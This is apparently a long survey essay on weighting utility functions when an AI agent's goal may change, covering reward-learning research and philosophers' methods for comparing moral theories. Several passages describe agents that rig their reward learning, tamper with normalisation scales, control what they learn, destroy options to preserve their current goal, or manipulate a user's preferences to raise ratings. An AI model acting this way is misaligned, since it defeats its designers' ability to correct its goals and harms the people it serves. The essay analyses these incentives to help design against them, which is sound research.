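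Applying min-max to policies avoids this. If odd and even are equally likely and the agent can't affect the number of stars, the wish adds 45 to the expected value of every policy, so the range of w stays at 10. A reply in the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* defends min-max on similar grounds, because min-max uses the expected utility of a policy rather than the highest conceivable utility.

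The protection lasts only while the agent cannot control whether the number of stars is odd or even. The ability to destroy one star would not give it this control, because destroying a star is as likely to change the number from odd to even as from even to odd. But if the agent could also count the stars, it could guarantee either result, and w's range would rise to 100. An agent acting on v might therefore develop both abilities before the designers set the scale. Its later self would make the number of stars odd, but would give w's ordinary concerns very little weight.

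### Changing the value of a shared anchor

Christiano proposes giving an extra dollar the same value on every utility function, which gives the agent a reason to change how much an extra dollar is worth. In the earlier example, the agent divides $100 between two goals with logarithmic value, so an extra dollar is worth 1/x on a goal that receives $x. Suppose the agent now has $100 to divide every year.

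If the agent spends $50 on each goal in the year when the designers set the scale, an extra dollar is worth the same on both. The functions then have equal influence, and the agent will keep spending $50 on each. But if it spends $90 on v and $10 on w, an extra dollar is worth nine times as much on w. To make a dollar worth the same on both, the designers reduce w's influence to a ninth of v's, so the agent will keep spending $90 and $10. It can get a larger share for v by starting with $99 and $1.

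Making a goal better off increases its weight. Christiano originally assumed that it would reduce the weight, which would have helped neglected goals recover, but later acknowledged the sign error in the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*.

The same error affected Christiano's suggestion to divide each function by the gap between its best policy and the policy the agent follows. If the agent follows A, the gap is 0 for v and 9 for w, so v has unlimited weight and the agent continues to follow A. If it follows B, w has unlimited weight and the agent likewise stays with B. Christiano noted that measuring each function's gain over a default, as the Nash solution does, would avoid the error, but he found this less appealing. It would also bring back the incentive to make the default worse for w.

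### A fixed scale or a recomputed one

The designers could set the scale once or recompute it as the agent's situation changes. Recomputing it gives the agent repeated opportunities to manipulate it and can magnify trivial differences. Suppose the agent's choices today can change v by 1, but its later choices can change v by at most 10^-10. To gain 1 on w, it must do the same thing every day for ten years. If the designers set the scale today, v and w both have a range of 1. If they recompute it in two days, they will multiply v by 10 billion, and the remaining difference of 10^-10 in v will count for as much as the full range of w.

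A fixed scale avoids this, but the agent can often predict that it will later regret the scale chosen. In the universe-size example, w's range is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000 and the designers divide by the average, so w ends up with either almost no influence or about twice what they intended. One could take this near-certain regret as a sign that the whole approach is mistaken.

Armstrong replies that any normalisation based on differences in expected future value will have this problem. Designers could normalise at an ideal past moment, when the agent knew less, but they would still have to choose that moment. Armstrong therefore favours normalising once, at a specific time, and thinks that regretting the weights is different from regretting an ordinary decision.

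A fixed scale can also give better expected outcomes. Suppose the agent must choose between gaining 1 on v and gaining everything at stake on w, which is equally likely to be 1 in a small universe or 1000 in a large one. If the designers recompute the scale after the agent learns the size of the universe, the two options always tie, and a coin toss gives an expected 0.5 on v and 250.25 on w. With a fixed scale, the agent follows v in the small universe and w in the large one, which gives an expected 0.5 on v and 500 on w. This is better for w and no worse for v. The commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* who worried about impossible outcomes recognised a similar counter-argument. Before anybody knows what is achievable, a Pareto-optimal way of combining the functions must not depend on what turns out to be achievable.

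Even if the designers set the scale only once, the agent has a reason to control what it learns before they do. Suppose v has a weight of 0.6 and w has 0.4. If the agent learns the size of the universe before the designers set the scale, it will follow v in either universe and expect to score 1 on v. If it learns the size afterwards, it will follow w in the large universe, where the weighted totals are 0.8 for w and 0.6 for v, and expect to score only 0.5 on v. An agent acting on v would hurry to learn the size before the scale is set. If the weights were reversed, it would wait until afterwards.

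The broad method in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* bases the scale on the agent's prior probabilities, which its later actions can't change. But the options an agent is likely to face depend partly on how it behaves. If the agent is disposed to create F whenever it can, an accurate prior will give F a high probability, and w will count for less from the start.

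### A scale based on a default policy

The designers could prevent this by calculating the scale from the options the agent would have had under a default policy they choose. If the default policy would never have created F, F has no effect on the scale, even if the agent creates it. The idea comes from research on agents that learn which reward function to maximise.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker is worth 10 on the banker's reward function, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 on the doctor's. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child will ask the mother, even if asking her lowers both rewards by 1, because 9 is still more than 1. The paper calls a learning process riggable if the agent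 can push the expected result in one direction like this.

The child's motive depends on the arbitrary zero points of the two functions. Adding 18 to the doctor's function would not change the preferences it represents, but becoming a doctor would then be worth 19 and the child would ask the father. A relabelling replaces the possible reward functions with others in a way that preserves weighted averages. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for every riggable process, some relabelling makes the agent's best policy certain to sacrifice reward on all the functions the agent might learn.

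Keeping the average result constant is not enough to prevent manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for losing instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is still 1/2, but the agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

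Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stronger condition. They call a process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function somebody writes on a paper in an envelope an hour from now, it has a reason to write the paper itself. It would have no such reason if it were told to maximise the function that somebody would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, because nothing it writes now can change what would have happened in its absence.

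This was tested in a small grid world where an agent could walk to the mother, the father, a pile of money or a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. One agent adopted the career named by the first parent it asked, or averaged the two reward functions if it asked neither. The other used the answer the mother would have given if the agent had followed a default policy of walking straight to her. The mother's answer counted as correct.

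| What the agent knows about the parents | Reward the first agent expects | Its correct reward | Reward of the agent with the default policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They will agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

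In the first case, the agent wasted steps asking the mother a question whose answer it already knew. In the second, it avoided both parents and took the money, because hearing "doctor" would have reduced its reward. In the third, it asked the father because he was closer, even though his answer was often wrong.

A default policy can be useful even if it performs badly. Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the method to the concert robot by asking whether a customer would have received a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's identification. Following that policy would give the robot an expected reward of −1 per person. But using it as a reference point removes the motive to hand out extra wristbands, and the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

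The same construction could set the divisors for v and w. For each way the world might be, the designers would specify the options the agent would have had after following the default policy, and calculate the divisors from those options. The agent then couldn't change the scale by creating disasters, installing extra buttons or leaving little money for pursuing w.

But the agent will usually be uncertain what the default policy would have led to, so it could still gain by controlling the evidence. Suppose the options are A to D, v's divisor is 10, and w's divisor is equally likely to be 5 or 20. If the later agent doesn't know which, it uses 0.125, the average of 1/5 and 1/20, and chooses B or C. If it finds out, it chooses A when the divisor is 20. The earlier agent, acting on v, would give up as much as 5 units of v to let the later agent find out. If the possible divisors were 5 and 50,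 the average of their reciprocals would be 0.11, and the later agent would choose A as long as it didn't know the divisor. The earlier agent would give up as much as 5 units of v to keep it from finding out.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives a more favourable result for a different kind of agent.

The agent in that 2019 paper pursues the counterfactual reward function from the start, so its only incentive to influence the function it has been given is to make it a more accurate guide to what a safe policy would have produced. An agent that acts on v first has no incentive to improve that accuracy.

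Basing the scale on a default policy also limits what people can change later. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the method is unsuitable if people want an event to give them actual control over the agent, because the agent responds to what would have happened rather than what did. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including exact definitions of words like "asking" and "parent". For a scale, they would also have to define what counts as an option.

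The scale may also fit the agent's real situation badly. Suppose the agent discovers a policy worth 1,000 on w and 0 on v, which the default policy would never have revealed. If both divisors are 10, that policy totals 100 and A totals 1.1, so the agent would prefer the new policy despite its value of 0 on v. An agent acting on v would therefore have a reason to avoid such discoveries.

The agent could also secure A by destroying whatever its later self would need for B, C and E. No choice of scale removes that motive, because the agent would be changing the available options rather than their weights. Exact compensation would remove both this motive and the motive to tamper with the scale.

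## How do philosophers compare value across moral theories?

People who are unsure which moral theory is true also face the question of how to put two utility functions on one scale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows everything relevant about the nets but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know what she ought to do.

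### Expected choiceworthiness

A popular answer treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. A moral theory gives each option a degree of choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. For each option, the person multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by their credence in that theory (the probability they give it) and adds up the results. They then choose the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this rule maximising expected choiceworthiness.

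Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates expected choiceworthiness with a lottery winner who wants to give the money away. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, on which giving to the Malaria Consortium is worth 1,000 and giving to close relatives is worth 10. They have a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours family, on which giving to the charity is worth 40 and giving to the relatives is worth 60. The expected choiceworthiness is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424 for the charity and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40 for the relatives, so maximising it means giving to the charity.

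Dividing the impartial theory's numbers by 100 doesn't change the theory, but the charity now scores 28 and the relatives about 36, so the relatives get the money. The rule therefore needs an intertheoretic comparison, a judgement of how much is at stake on one theory relative to another.

It can be hard to find a common scale for two theories, such as average and total utilitarianism. Suppose a policy would replace a population of 1 billion people, each with a welfare of 10, with 4 billion people who each have a welfare of 5. Total welfare would rise by 10 billion, and average welfare would fall by 5. The two theories therefore disagree about whether to adopt the policy, and neither gives us a way to tell whether the gain is larger than the loss.

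Makins separates two difficulties. The Scale Problem is that a theory's unit of value is arbitrary. It affects even someone who is certain that benefits to worse-off people count for more and is unsure only how much more. The Reference Problem is that some theories differ so much about what makes an act choiceworthy that their numbers may not measure the same thing.

The rule is attractive mainly because it takes account of stakes. Someone who thinks that eating meat is probably fine, but might be a grave wrong, has a reason to avoid it, just as a careful driver has a reason to wear a seatbelt. But the same feature can let an improbable theory determine what a person should do. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* describes someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the rest of their credence to a view that forbids lying unless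 the lie would do as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If both views put the same value on a life, then under the rule this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

### Lockhart's principle of equity

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that we should treat every theory's best available option as equally good and every theory's worst as equally bad. This is min-max normalisation, applied separately to each decision. It is easy to apply and prevents any theory from dominating just because its values are larger numbers. For the lottery winner, both theories' values now run from 0 to 1, so the charity scores 0.4 and the relatives 0.6.

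Andrew Sepielli, who had offered mean-max as an alternative that seemed equally fair, also found a more damaging problem with Lockhart's principle, which is that the comparison between two theories changes from one decision to the next. According to Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Sepielli showed that the principle can therefore require someone to choose an option knowing that another is better on every theory they take seriously.

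For example, suppose someone has a credence of 1/3 in each of three theories and is offered three projects, one after another. Each project is worth 1 on two of the theories and −10 on the third, and the theory that assigns −10 is different each time. Declining a project is worth 0. Lockhart's principle shrinks the loss of 10 to the same size as the gains of 1, so accepting scores 2/3, declining scores 1/3, and the person accepts all three projects. Together the projects are worth 1 + 1 − 10 = −8 on every theory, while declining them all would have been worth 0.

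Setting the scale once, for all decisions, avoids this problem. Sepielli suggested, without endorsing it, a version in which the best conceivable option has the same value under every theory, and so does the worst. But under most forms of consequentialism there is no best or worst conceivable option, because a world could always contain more happiness or more suffering.

Giving theories equal ranges causes problems even when each theory has a range. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the remaining 1% to an absolutist theory that divides acts into permitted and forbidden, and forbids all lying. If the two ranges are equal, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie should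 therefore not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

### An equal say for every theory

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think we can choose between normalisations by asking which one gives equally credible theories equal influence on decisions. They call this the principle of equal say. It is meant to keep the method neutral about which moral theory is right.

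In the population example, the choice of scale can strongly favor one theory. We could make average and total utilitarianism agree about worlds that contain only one person, where total and average welfare are the same. The policy's gain of 10 billion in total welfare would then outweigh its loss of 5 in average welfare for anybody with a credence in total utilitarianism above about 1 in 2 billion. Or we could make the theories agree about changes to everybody's welfare in a world of 10^100 people. We would then have to divide the total theory's numbers by 10^100, and the loss would outweigh the gain almost regardless of the person's credences.

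One objection to giving moral theories equal say is that fairness is owed to people, not theories. If little is at stake on a theory, we should represent it that way. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. But they point out that a normalisation can have other purposes, such as limiting the influence of extreme theories even if true comparisons exist, or allowing a reasonable decision if none exist. The objection has much less force against these uses.

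To make the idea precise, they give two proofs that lead to variance normalisation. The first measures a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest uniform theory, which is one that gives every option the same choiceworthiness and so has no influence on any decision.

With n options, we can treat a theory's n scores as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The uniform theories then form a straight line, because all their coordinates are equal. The shortest path from a theory to this line meets it at a right angle, at the point where every coordinate equals the theory's mean score, m. If the scores are c₁ to cₙ, the length of the path is

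√((c₁ − m)² + … + (cₙ − m)²).

This is the standard deviation multiplied by √n. Since n is the same for every theory, theories are equally far from the line exactly when they have the same variance.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many options, that they all count equally, and that our measure of distance should be Euclidean. We could instead add up the differences between the theory's scores and the uniform theory's, or use only the largest difference. The table compares a theory that gives four options scores of 10, 10, 0 and 0 with one that gives them 10, 5, 5 and 0.

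| Measure of distance | Theory with scores 10, 10, 0, 0 | Theory with scores 10, 5, 5, 0 | What equal say requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | 5 | 5 | Equal ranges |
| Euclidean distance | 10 | 7.07 | Equal variances |
| Sum of the differences | 20 | 10 | Equal average distances from the median |

If we use the largest difference, we should leave the two theories as they are, as min-max normalisation does. With Euclidean distance, a point on the 10, 5, 5, 0 theory should count for 1.41 times as much as a point on the other, and with the sum of the differences it should count for twice as much. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer Euclidean distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they concede that it isn't obviously correct. They think the argument mainly reduces the number of candidate methods, since it doesn't support mean-max or min-mean.

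The second proof uses the idea of voting power, which is the probability that a single vote decides an election if all the ways other people might vote are equally likely. In place of a vote, the proof uses a tiny increase, p, in someone's credence in a theory.

Suppose a theory values option A above option B by an amount d. Raising our credence in the theory by p shifts the comparison of expected value towards A by about p × d. This changes the decision only if B was ahead by less than that. If all small leads are about equally likely, the probability of a change is proportional to p × d, so doubling d doubles the probability. Averaging d over all pairs of options gives the theory's mean difference. So if equal say means an equal chance of changing the decision, we should use mean-difference normalisation.

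A theory's expected gain from a choice between two options depends on its chance of deciding the outcome and on how much it gains when it does. If d is the difference in value that the theory assigns to the two options, the chance is proportional to d and the gain is d, so the expected gain is proportional to d². For two options drawn at random, the average of d² is twice the variance of the theory's values, so theories have the same expected gain when their variances are equal.

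Measuring a theory's gain requires a scale, and the theories have no common scale until we choose one. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore require the same normalisation for measuring gains as for making decisions. Doubling a theory's scale then doubles both its chance of being decisive and the size of its gain, so its expected gain quadruples. To give every theory the same expected gain, we must give them all the same variance.

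This proof assumes that, before we know which theories the person believes, no option is more likely to win than another and close contests are possible. It also assumes that the probability of having an option doesn't depend on what else is available, and it needs technical conditions to ensure that the averages exist. Decisions between three or more options add nothing, because a near-tie between three options is so improbable that it disappears from the calculation as p shrinks to zero.

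The independence assumption is doubtful for real decisions. Somebody who can tell a lie can nearly always stay silent too, so the two options are usually available together. People can also disagree about what counts as influence, and therefore about whether to use the mean difference or the variance. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour variance because it is the only method that both arguments support, and because they find the versions of the arguments that support it more natural.

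Even so, Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, notes that it is technically difficult to make variance normalisation well defined. The normalisation can also change when somebody learns an irrelevant fact, as in the earlier example of the coloured star. A practical objection is that nobody knows where a given act falls among all the options they might ever face. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that they are describing which decision is correct, which is a separate question from what rule people should try to follow.

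### Points on which theories agree

Normalisations look only at the pattern of a theory's numbers. Tarsney proposes that we look at what the theories value. His example is Clara, who is certain that pleasure is good and that only the consequences of her acts matter, but is unsure whether beauty is also valuable in itself. On one of her theories only pleasure counts. On the other, some amount of beauty is worth as much as one unit of pleasure, and we can use that amount as the unit of beauty. If p is her credence in the theory on which only pleasure counts, an option's expected value is

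pleasure + (1 − p) × beauty.

Suppose p is 0.7, a museum visit would give 4 units of pleasure and 10 of beauty, and a party would give 6 units of pleasure and no beauty. The museum scores 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 7 and the party scores 6, so Clara should go to the museum. No normalisation is needed because she has no doubts about the value of pleasure, so it can serve as a unit for both theories.

The method can also connect theories that have no values in common. Suppose someone has some credence in each of three theories. On the first, only pleasure matters, on the second, only knowledge matters, and on the third, both do. The third theory sets an exchange rate between pleasure and knowledge, which puts the other two on the same scale.

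Two theories may agree that pleasure is valuable without agreeing how valuable it is. In Tarsney's example, Clara thinks that pleasure alone matters if there are objective moral facts, and that otherwise morality consists in pursuing whatever people happen to value, which includes pleasure. Both views value pleasure, but there is no obvious reason to think a unit of it has the same value in each. Tarsney accepts this, but replies that people are often unsure what else is valuable without having such doubts about pleasure.

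A shared unit also doesn't help if the theories share several goods and disagree about their relative value. In the earlier example of humans and elephants, the answer depended on which one served as the unit. Tarsney's approach can handle such a case only if the person is sure about the value of one of the shared goods and unsure about the other, as Clara is.

Sepielli had earlier suggested comparing theories by looking for ratios they share. Suppose the gap between options A and B is twice the gap between B and C on two theories. Sepielli inferred that the gap between A and B was the same size on both. But the theories may also share ratios in another set of options, and the two sets can imply different exchange rates. If A, B and C score 3, 1 and 0 on both theories, the exchange rate is 1. If three other options score 2, 1 and 0 on the first theory and 20, 10 and 0 on the second, the exchange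 rate is 10. Sepielli gave up the proposal in 2010 for this reason, and MacAskill later made the same objection.

Tarsney doesn't claim that every pair of theories has enough in common to be compared. It is hard to see, for example, what could connect utilitarianism with an absolute ban on killing the innocent. Tarsney aims to answer philosophers who reject weighing theories altogether because they think comparisons are impossible. If people like Clara can compare theories, she has no reason to stop just because others can't.

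### Comparisons as the result of deliberation

The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested working backwards from what a morally uncertain person ought to do. We may sometimes have a clear view of this, and can then calculate which comparison between theories would justify it.

For example, suppose someone is equally divided between total utilitarianism and a view on which only existing people matter. On the total view, creating a happy person and saving an existing person are each worth 1. On the other view, creating a person is worth nothing and saving an existing person is worth an unknown amount, x. After careful thought, this person concludes that creating ten happy people and saving one existing person are equally good choices. That means 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5x, so x is 9.

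The person can then use this figure to decide cases where they have no clear view. If their credence in the total theory rises to 0.8, saving one person is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6. Creating n people is worth 0.8n, so it is better if n is at least 4.

Tarsney objects that this doesn't explain why saving a life should be worth 9 on one view and 1 on the other. Riedener answers with a constructivist account, on which there are no comparisons between theories apart from facts about people who are morally uncertain. The comparisons are the outcome of an ideal deliberation about what to do given one's uncertainty, conducted according to norms for forming beliefs. If that is right, we don't need a further explanation in the theories themselves. Riedener also considers this account more economical than some rivals, since it doesn't require facts about value beyond those in the theories.

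The account's results depend on which norms the deliberation follows. Riedener discusses one such norm, conservatism, which here means revising one's moral beliefs as little as possible. Several philosophers reject conservatism in general, because merely holding a belief doesn't seem to be a reason to keep it. Riedener suggests in reply that people may have a fallible ability to detect moral facts, which would make their moral beliefs evidence.

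A conservative deliberation also starts from the beliefs a person already has, so somebody who thought twenty new people were as good as one existing life would arrive at 19 instead of 9. A constructivist can accept this, but then has to say that how much is at stake on a theory may differ from person to person.

### A universal scale

MacAskill has argued that the comparisons don't depend on anybody's deliberation. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* summarises his analogy with electric charge. The choice of unit is arbitrary, but one object really does have more charge than another. Similarly, acts might have real degrees of choiceworthiness, and each moral theory would be a hypothesis about those degrees. The theories would then share a universal scale, even if they had no values in common.

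One advantage of this view is that it allows for amplified theories, which MacAskill and colleagues argue are possible. An amplified theory ranks options as the original does, but the differences in value between them are larger. For example, someone might think that only pleasure and pain matter but be unsure how much. A normalisation would give the amplified theory and the original the same differences in value, so it could not represent this uncertainty.

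Makins says that supporters of a universal scale must describe it adequately and give a reason to believe it exists. The analogy with charge helps more with the description than with the evidence. We can compare two charges by the forces they exert, but an amplified theory recommends exactly the same acts as the original to anyone certain of it. The two differ only in how much they count against other theories. A supporter can reply that we understand the claim that morality matters more than we thought, and that this claim would make no sense without a scale independent of any one theory. But understanding the claim doesn't tell us how to convert value between two actual theories.

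### Value without theories

Jennifer Rose Carr argued in 2020 that we can maximise expected value without comparing theories, by dividing our credence among hypotheses about how valuable an option really is instead of among theories. Carr describes this value de dicto, that is, as "the genuine degree of choiceworthiness, whatever it is". If we think an act's true value is equally likely to be 2 or 10, its expected value is 6. Both numbers are guesses about the same quantity, so they already share a unit.

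The strongest objection concerns how anyone could be justified in assigning credences like these. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, imagines a man who is unsure whether he may eat fish. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, recommends that he maximise one function, and W. D. Ross, who believed in several distinct moral duties, recommends another in a newly discovered manuscript. The man doesn't think of these as theories and only wants to know which function gives the right answer. But he has no reason to believe that the functions use the same unit, so he still needs an exchange rate between them.

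Aboodi thinks the proposal can work for someone who constructs all the hypotheses herself. His example is a woman who usually feels that animal suffering is negligible next to human concerns, but suspects that this is a prejudice. She first assumes the feeling is correct. If a neutral act is worth 0 and eating the fish is worth 1, she judges that going without it is worth −1.

Using the same unit, she then assumes that the feeling is a prejudice. Going without the fish would frustrate her as much as before, so it is still worth −1, but eating it is now worth −6. If the two assumptions are equally likely, the expected value is −2.5 for eating the fish and −1 for going without it, so she should go without it. The exchange rate needs no further justification because she used one unit throughout.

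Aboodi adds that she could equally have described the two assumptions as theories, and the comparison would have been equally justified. So the comparison is possible because she knows how she constructed the hypotheses, and Carr's proposal may work only in cases where comparing theories is unproblematic anyway.

Makins proposes a different way to obtain a single unit. The person asks how much they would want an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory gives it. The answers all describe the strength of one person's desires. This works even for a list of commandments without numbers. Somebody can imagine that lying is absolutely forbidden and then consider how much they would still want to tell a friend a comforting lie about her singing.

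It also limits the influence of extreme theories. The lottery winner, for example, can suppose that an extravagant theory is true without wanting to do what it requires a billion times as much as anything else. If a person does have such extreme desires, Makins sees nothing odd in their decisions reflecting them.

Richard Bradley has argued that desires under different suppositions cannot be compared, because a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things and not part of what we evaluate. Makins replies that we make such comparisons all the time. For example, someone may want to go to the beach if it is sunny but not at all if it rains. We also compare the likelihood of one thing under one supposition with the likelihood of another thing under a different supposition.

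A more basic worry is that the proposal is too lenient, since someone who cares little about morality can give every moral theory small numbers. Makins accepts this because he is asking only what is rational given one's desires. A person can be perfectly rational in this sense and still deserve moral criticism. But this means people like Alice, who want to do what is right, can't use the method to find out how much importance each theory ought to have.

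### Theories that only rank options

Most of these methods assume that every theory specifies the relative sizes of the gaps between options, but a theory might only rank them. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, also by Carr, calls this the hard problem and the search for a common scale the easy problem.

One simple way to compare theories is a voting method that uses only each theory's ranking of the options, but this discards the information some theories give about how much is at stake. Another is to turn the rankings into numbers by giving the worst option 1 point, the next 2 points, and so on, but this assumes that the gaps between adjacent options are all equal, which a ranking doesn't imply.

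Carr questions whether theories that only rank options deserve any credence. Suppose the options are giving $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, giving it $4,999, and bombing a school. Such a theory can rank these correctly, but it does not imply that the bombing is far worse than either donation. Carr finds it more plausible that some theories contain incomplete information about how much better one option is than another. We can represent such a theory by a set of functions, each of which fills in the missing information differently. The choiceworthiness of an act may then be a range.

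One rule for such cases allows an act if it is best according to at least one function in the set. This works well enough for a single theory, but runs into trouble when somebody is uncertain between two. To calculate an expected value, we have to pair a function from one theory with a function from the other, and the result can depend on how we pair them. Carr gives an example with two equally credible theories, each represented by two functions:

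| Pairing | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Acts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First functions together, second functions together | 4.5 or 0 | 1 or 2 | A and B |
| Each first function with the other theory's second | 2.5 or 2 | 1.5 either way | A only |

Neither theory seems to provide a reason to prefer one pairing over the other. Even if the theories share a unit, that doesn't determine which functions belong together.

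We could avoid the choice by including all four pairs, which would allow both acts. But this can erase comparisons that ought to be clear. Suppose two theories agree completely about the value of self-realisation but leave its exact value open, and only one of them also values happiness. An act that produces both should always be more choiceworthy on the theory that values happiness. If we include every pair, some will give self-realisation a low value on that theory and a high value on the other, which will reverse the order.

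We could instead use only the highest and lowest values on each theory, which makes pairing unnecessary but ignores other facts that matter. Someone torn between a Taiwanese restaurant and an Indian one may still be torn if the Taiwanese restaurant offers a $1 discount, but they would certainly rather eat there with the discount than without it. A method that uses only the highest and lowest values cannot represent both attitudes.

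Carr's preferred solution is a version of her earlier proposal, which uses the genuine degree of choiceworthiness instead of separate theories and so has no sets of functions to pair up. For a theory that gives only a ranking, Carr expects most of the usable rules to be extremely permissive, ruling out an act only if some alternative is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. She takes this as a further sign that few credible theories give only a ranking.

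In their book, MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness when the theories contain enough information, and other rules when they don't. This approach fits the rule to the information the theories provide, but it requires several rules instead of one.

### Acting on one's favourite theory

Some philosophers conclude that we should stop trying to weigh moral theories against each other. Edward Gracely in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman in 2014, defended the view that people should act on whichever theory they find most probable. Their strongest argument is that this requires no comparison of value across theories. A person only has to know which theory they find most credible and what it recommends, so it doesn't matter how each theory's values are put into numbers.

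The most serious objection is that the view ignores stakes. On this view, somebody who is 51% confident that eating meat is slightly better than not eating it, and 49% confident that it is a terrible wrong, should eat it. A defender can reply that the objection assumes theories can be compared, which is in dispute. If they cannot, nobody can say that more is at stake on the second theory than on the first. This is a good reply where comparison is impossible, but Clara can compare her theories. If she follows the more probable one, she will ignore beauty altogether as long as her credence in the theory that values it is below one half.

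The view's advice can also depend on how we count theories. Suppose somebody has a credence of 0.4 in a theory based on rights and 0.6 in utilitarianism. On this view, they should follow utilitarianism if we count it as one theory, but the theory based on rights if we divide utilitarianism into three versions with a credence of 0.2 each. A defender could count two versions as one theory if they never disagree about what to do. But versions of utilitarianism disagree in some cases, so they would still count as separate theories, even when the person faces a decision where all three recommend the same act.

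Choosing whichever option is most likely to be right would solve this problem, since the probabilities of the three versions would then add up to 0.6, but it would still ignore stakes. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord reject both approaches and argue that people should consider stakes as well as probabilities. They limit their claim to cases where it is possible to maximise expected choiceworthiness, so it doesn't rule out acting on a favourite theory when no comparison can be made.

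## Does the parallel with moral uncertainty hold?

An agent whose goal may change is in a similar position to someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each has several utility functions but can make only one decision, and the functions have arbitrary units.

The formulas match too. Armstrong begins the 2015 paper with an agent that weights each candidate utility function by the probability that it is correct, and maximises the sum. If w has probability p and v has the rest, the agent maximises

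(1 − p)E(v) + pE(w).

This is the same as expected choiceworthiness. It is also what an uncompensated agent maximises if its goal is now v and will change to w with probability p. Here, E(v) is the expected value of v if the agent keeps its goal, and E(w) is the expected value of w if its goal changes. But p then measures something different, and the agent may be able to change it.

### Zero points

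If the designers write the new goal as w + b, the sum rises by pb. As long as p is fixed, this doesn't change the order of the options. With a p of 0.3 and a b of 100, for example, every option gains 30. Multiplying w by 100, however, can change the order. A morally uncertain person therefore needs comparable units but not comparable zero points. MacAskill and colleagues call these two separate conditions unit-comparability and level-comparability.

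Adding a constant to only one of the goals matters if the agent can affect p. Suppose the agent expects 40 on v if it keeps its goal and 5 on w if its goal changes, and it can raise the probability of a change from 0.5 to 0.9. Doing so would lower its expected total from 22.5 to 8.5, so it has a motive to leave the probability alone. If the designers write the new goal as w + 100, the same act raises the total from 72.5 to 98.5. In general, adding b to w increases the payoff from raising p by b times the increase in p. For an uncompensated agent that can influence the change, the two goals therefore need comparable zero points as well as comparable units. Adding 100 to both goals would not change the agent's incentive, because the total would rise by 100 whatever p was.

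A morally uncertain person can change their future credences, but the p that matters to their decision is their present credence. A student who is evenly divided between average and total utilitarianism could go to a lecture that is sure to convert them to the total view. The lecture wouldn't make the total view true. In deciding whether to go, the student uses their present credences to weigh what each theory implies about the consequences, including how they would behave after being converted. Adding 100 to the total view's numbers adds 50 to both going and staying at home, so it doesn't affect the choice. For the agent, however, p is the probability of an event that determines which function its total will contain, so making the event more likely makes the agent more likely to receive b.

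Exact compensation replaces E(w) with E(w) + E(v) − E(w). The sum is then E(v), whatever p and b are, so the student is again indifferent to zero points.

The same problem arises when an AI system can change the preferences of the people it serves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at 100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time will convert him whenever it has more than two steps to act.

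This result depends on the zero point of the converted Bob's ratings. If we subtract 200 from all of them, his preferences as a conspiracy theorist stay the same, but he now rates each exposure at −100. The system's best option is then to leave him alone.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to all the preferences the person might come to have. Changing a zero point or a unit can't create or remove this ambiguity, because it doesn't change which policies are best for each version of Bob. But it can change which version the system favours when adding up their ratings.

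### Cake or Death

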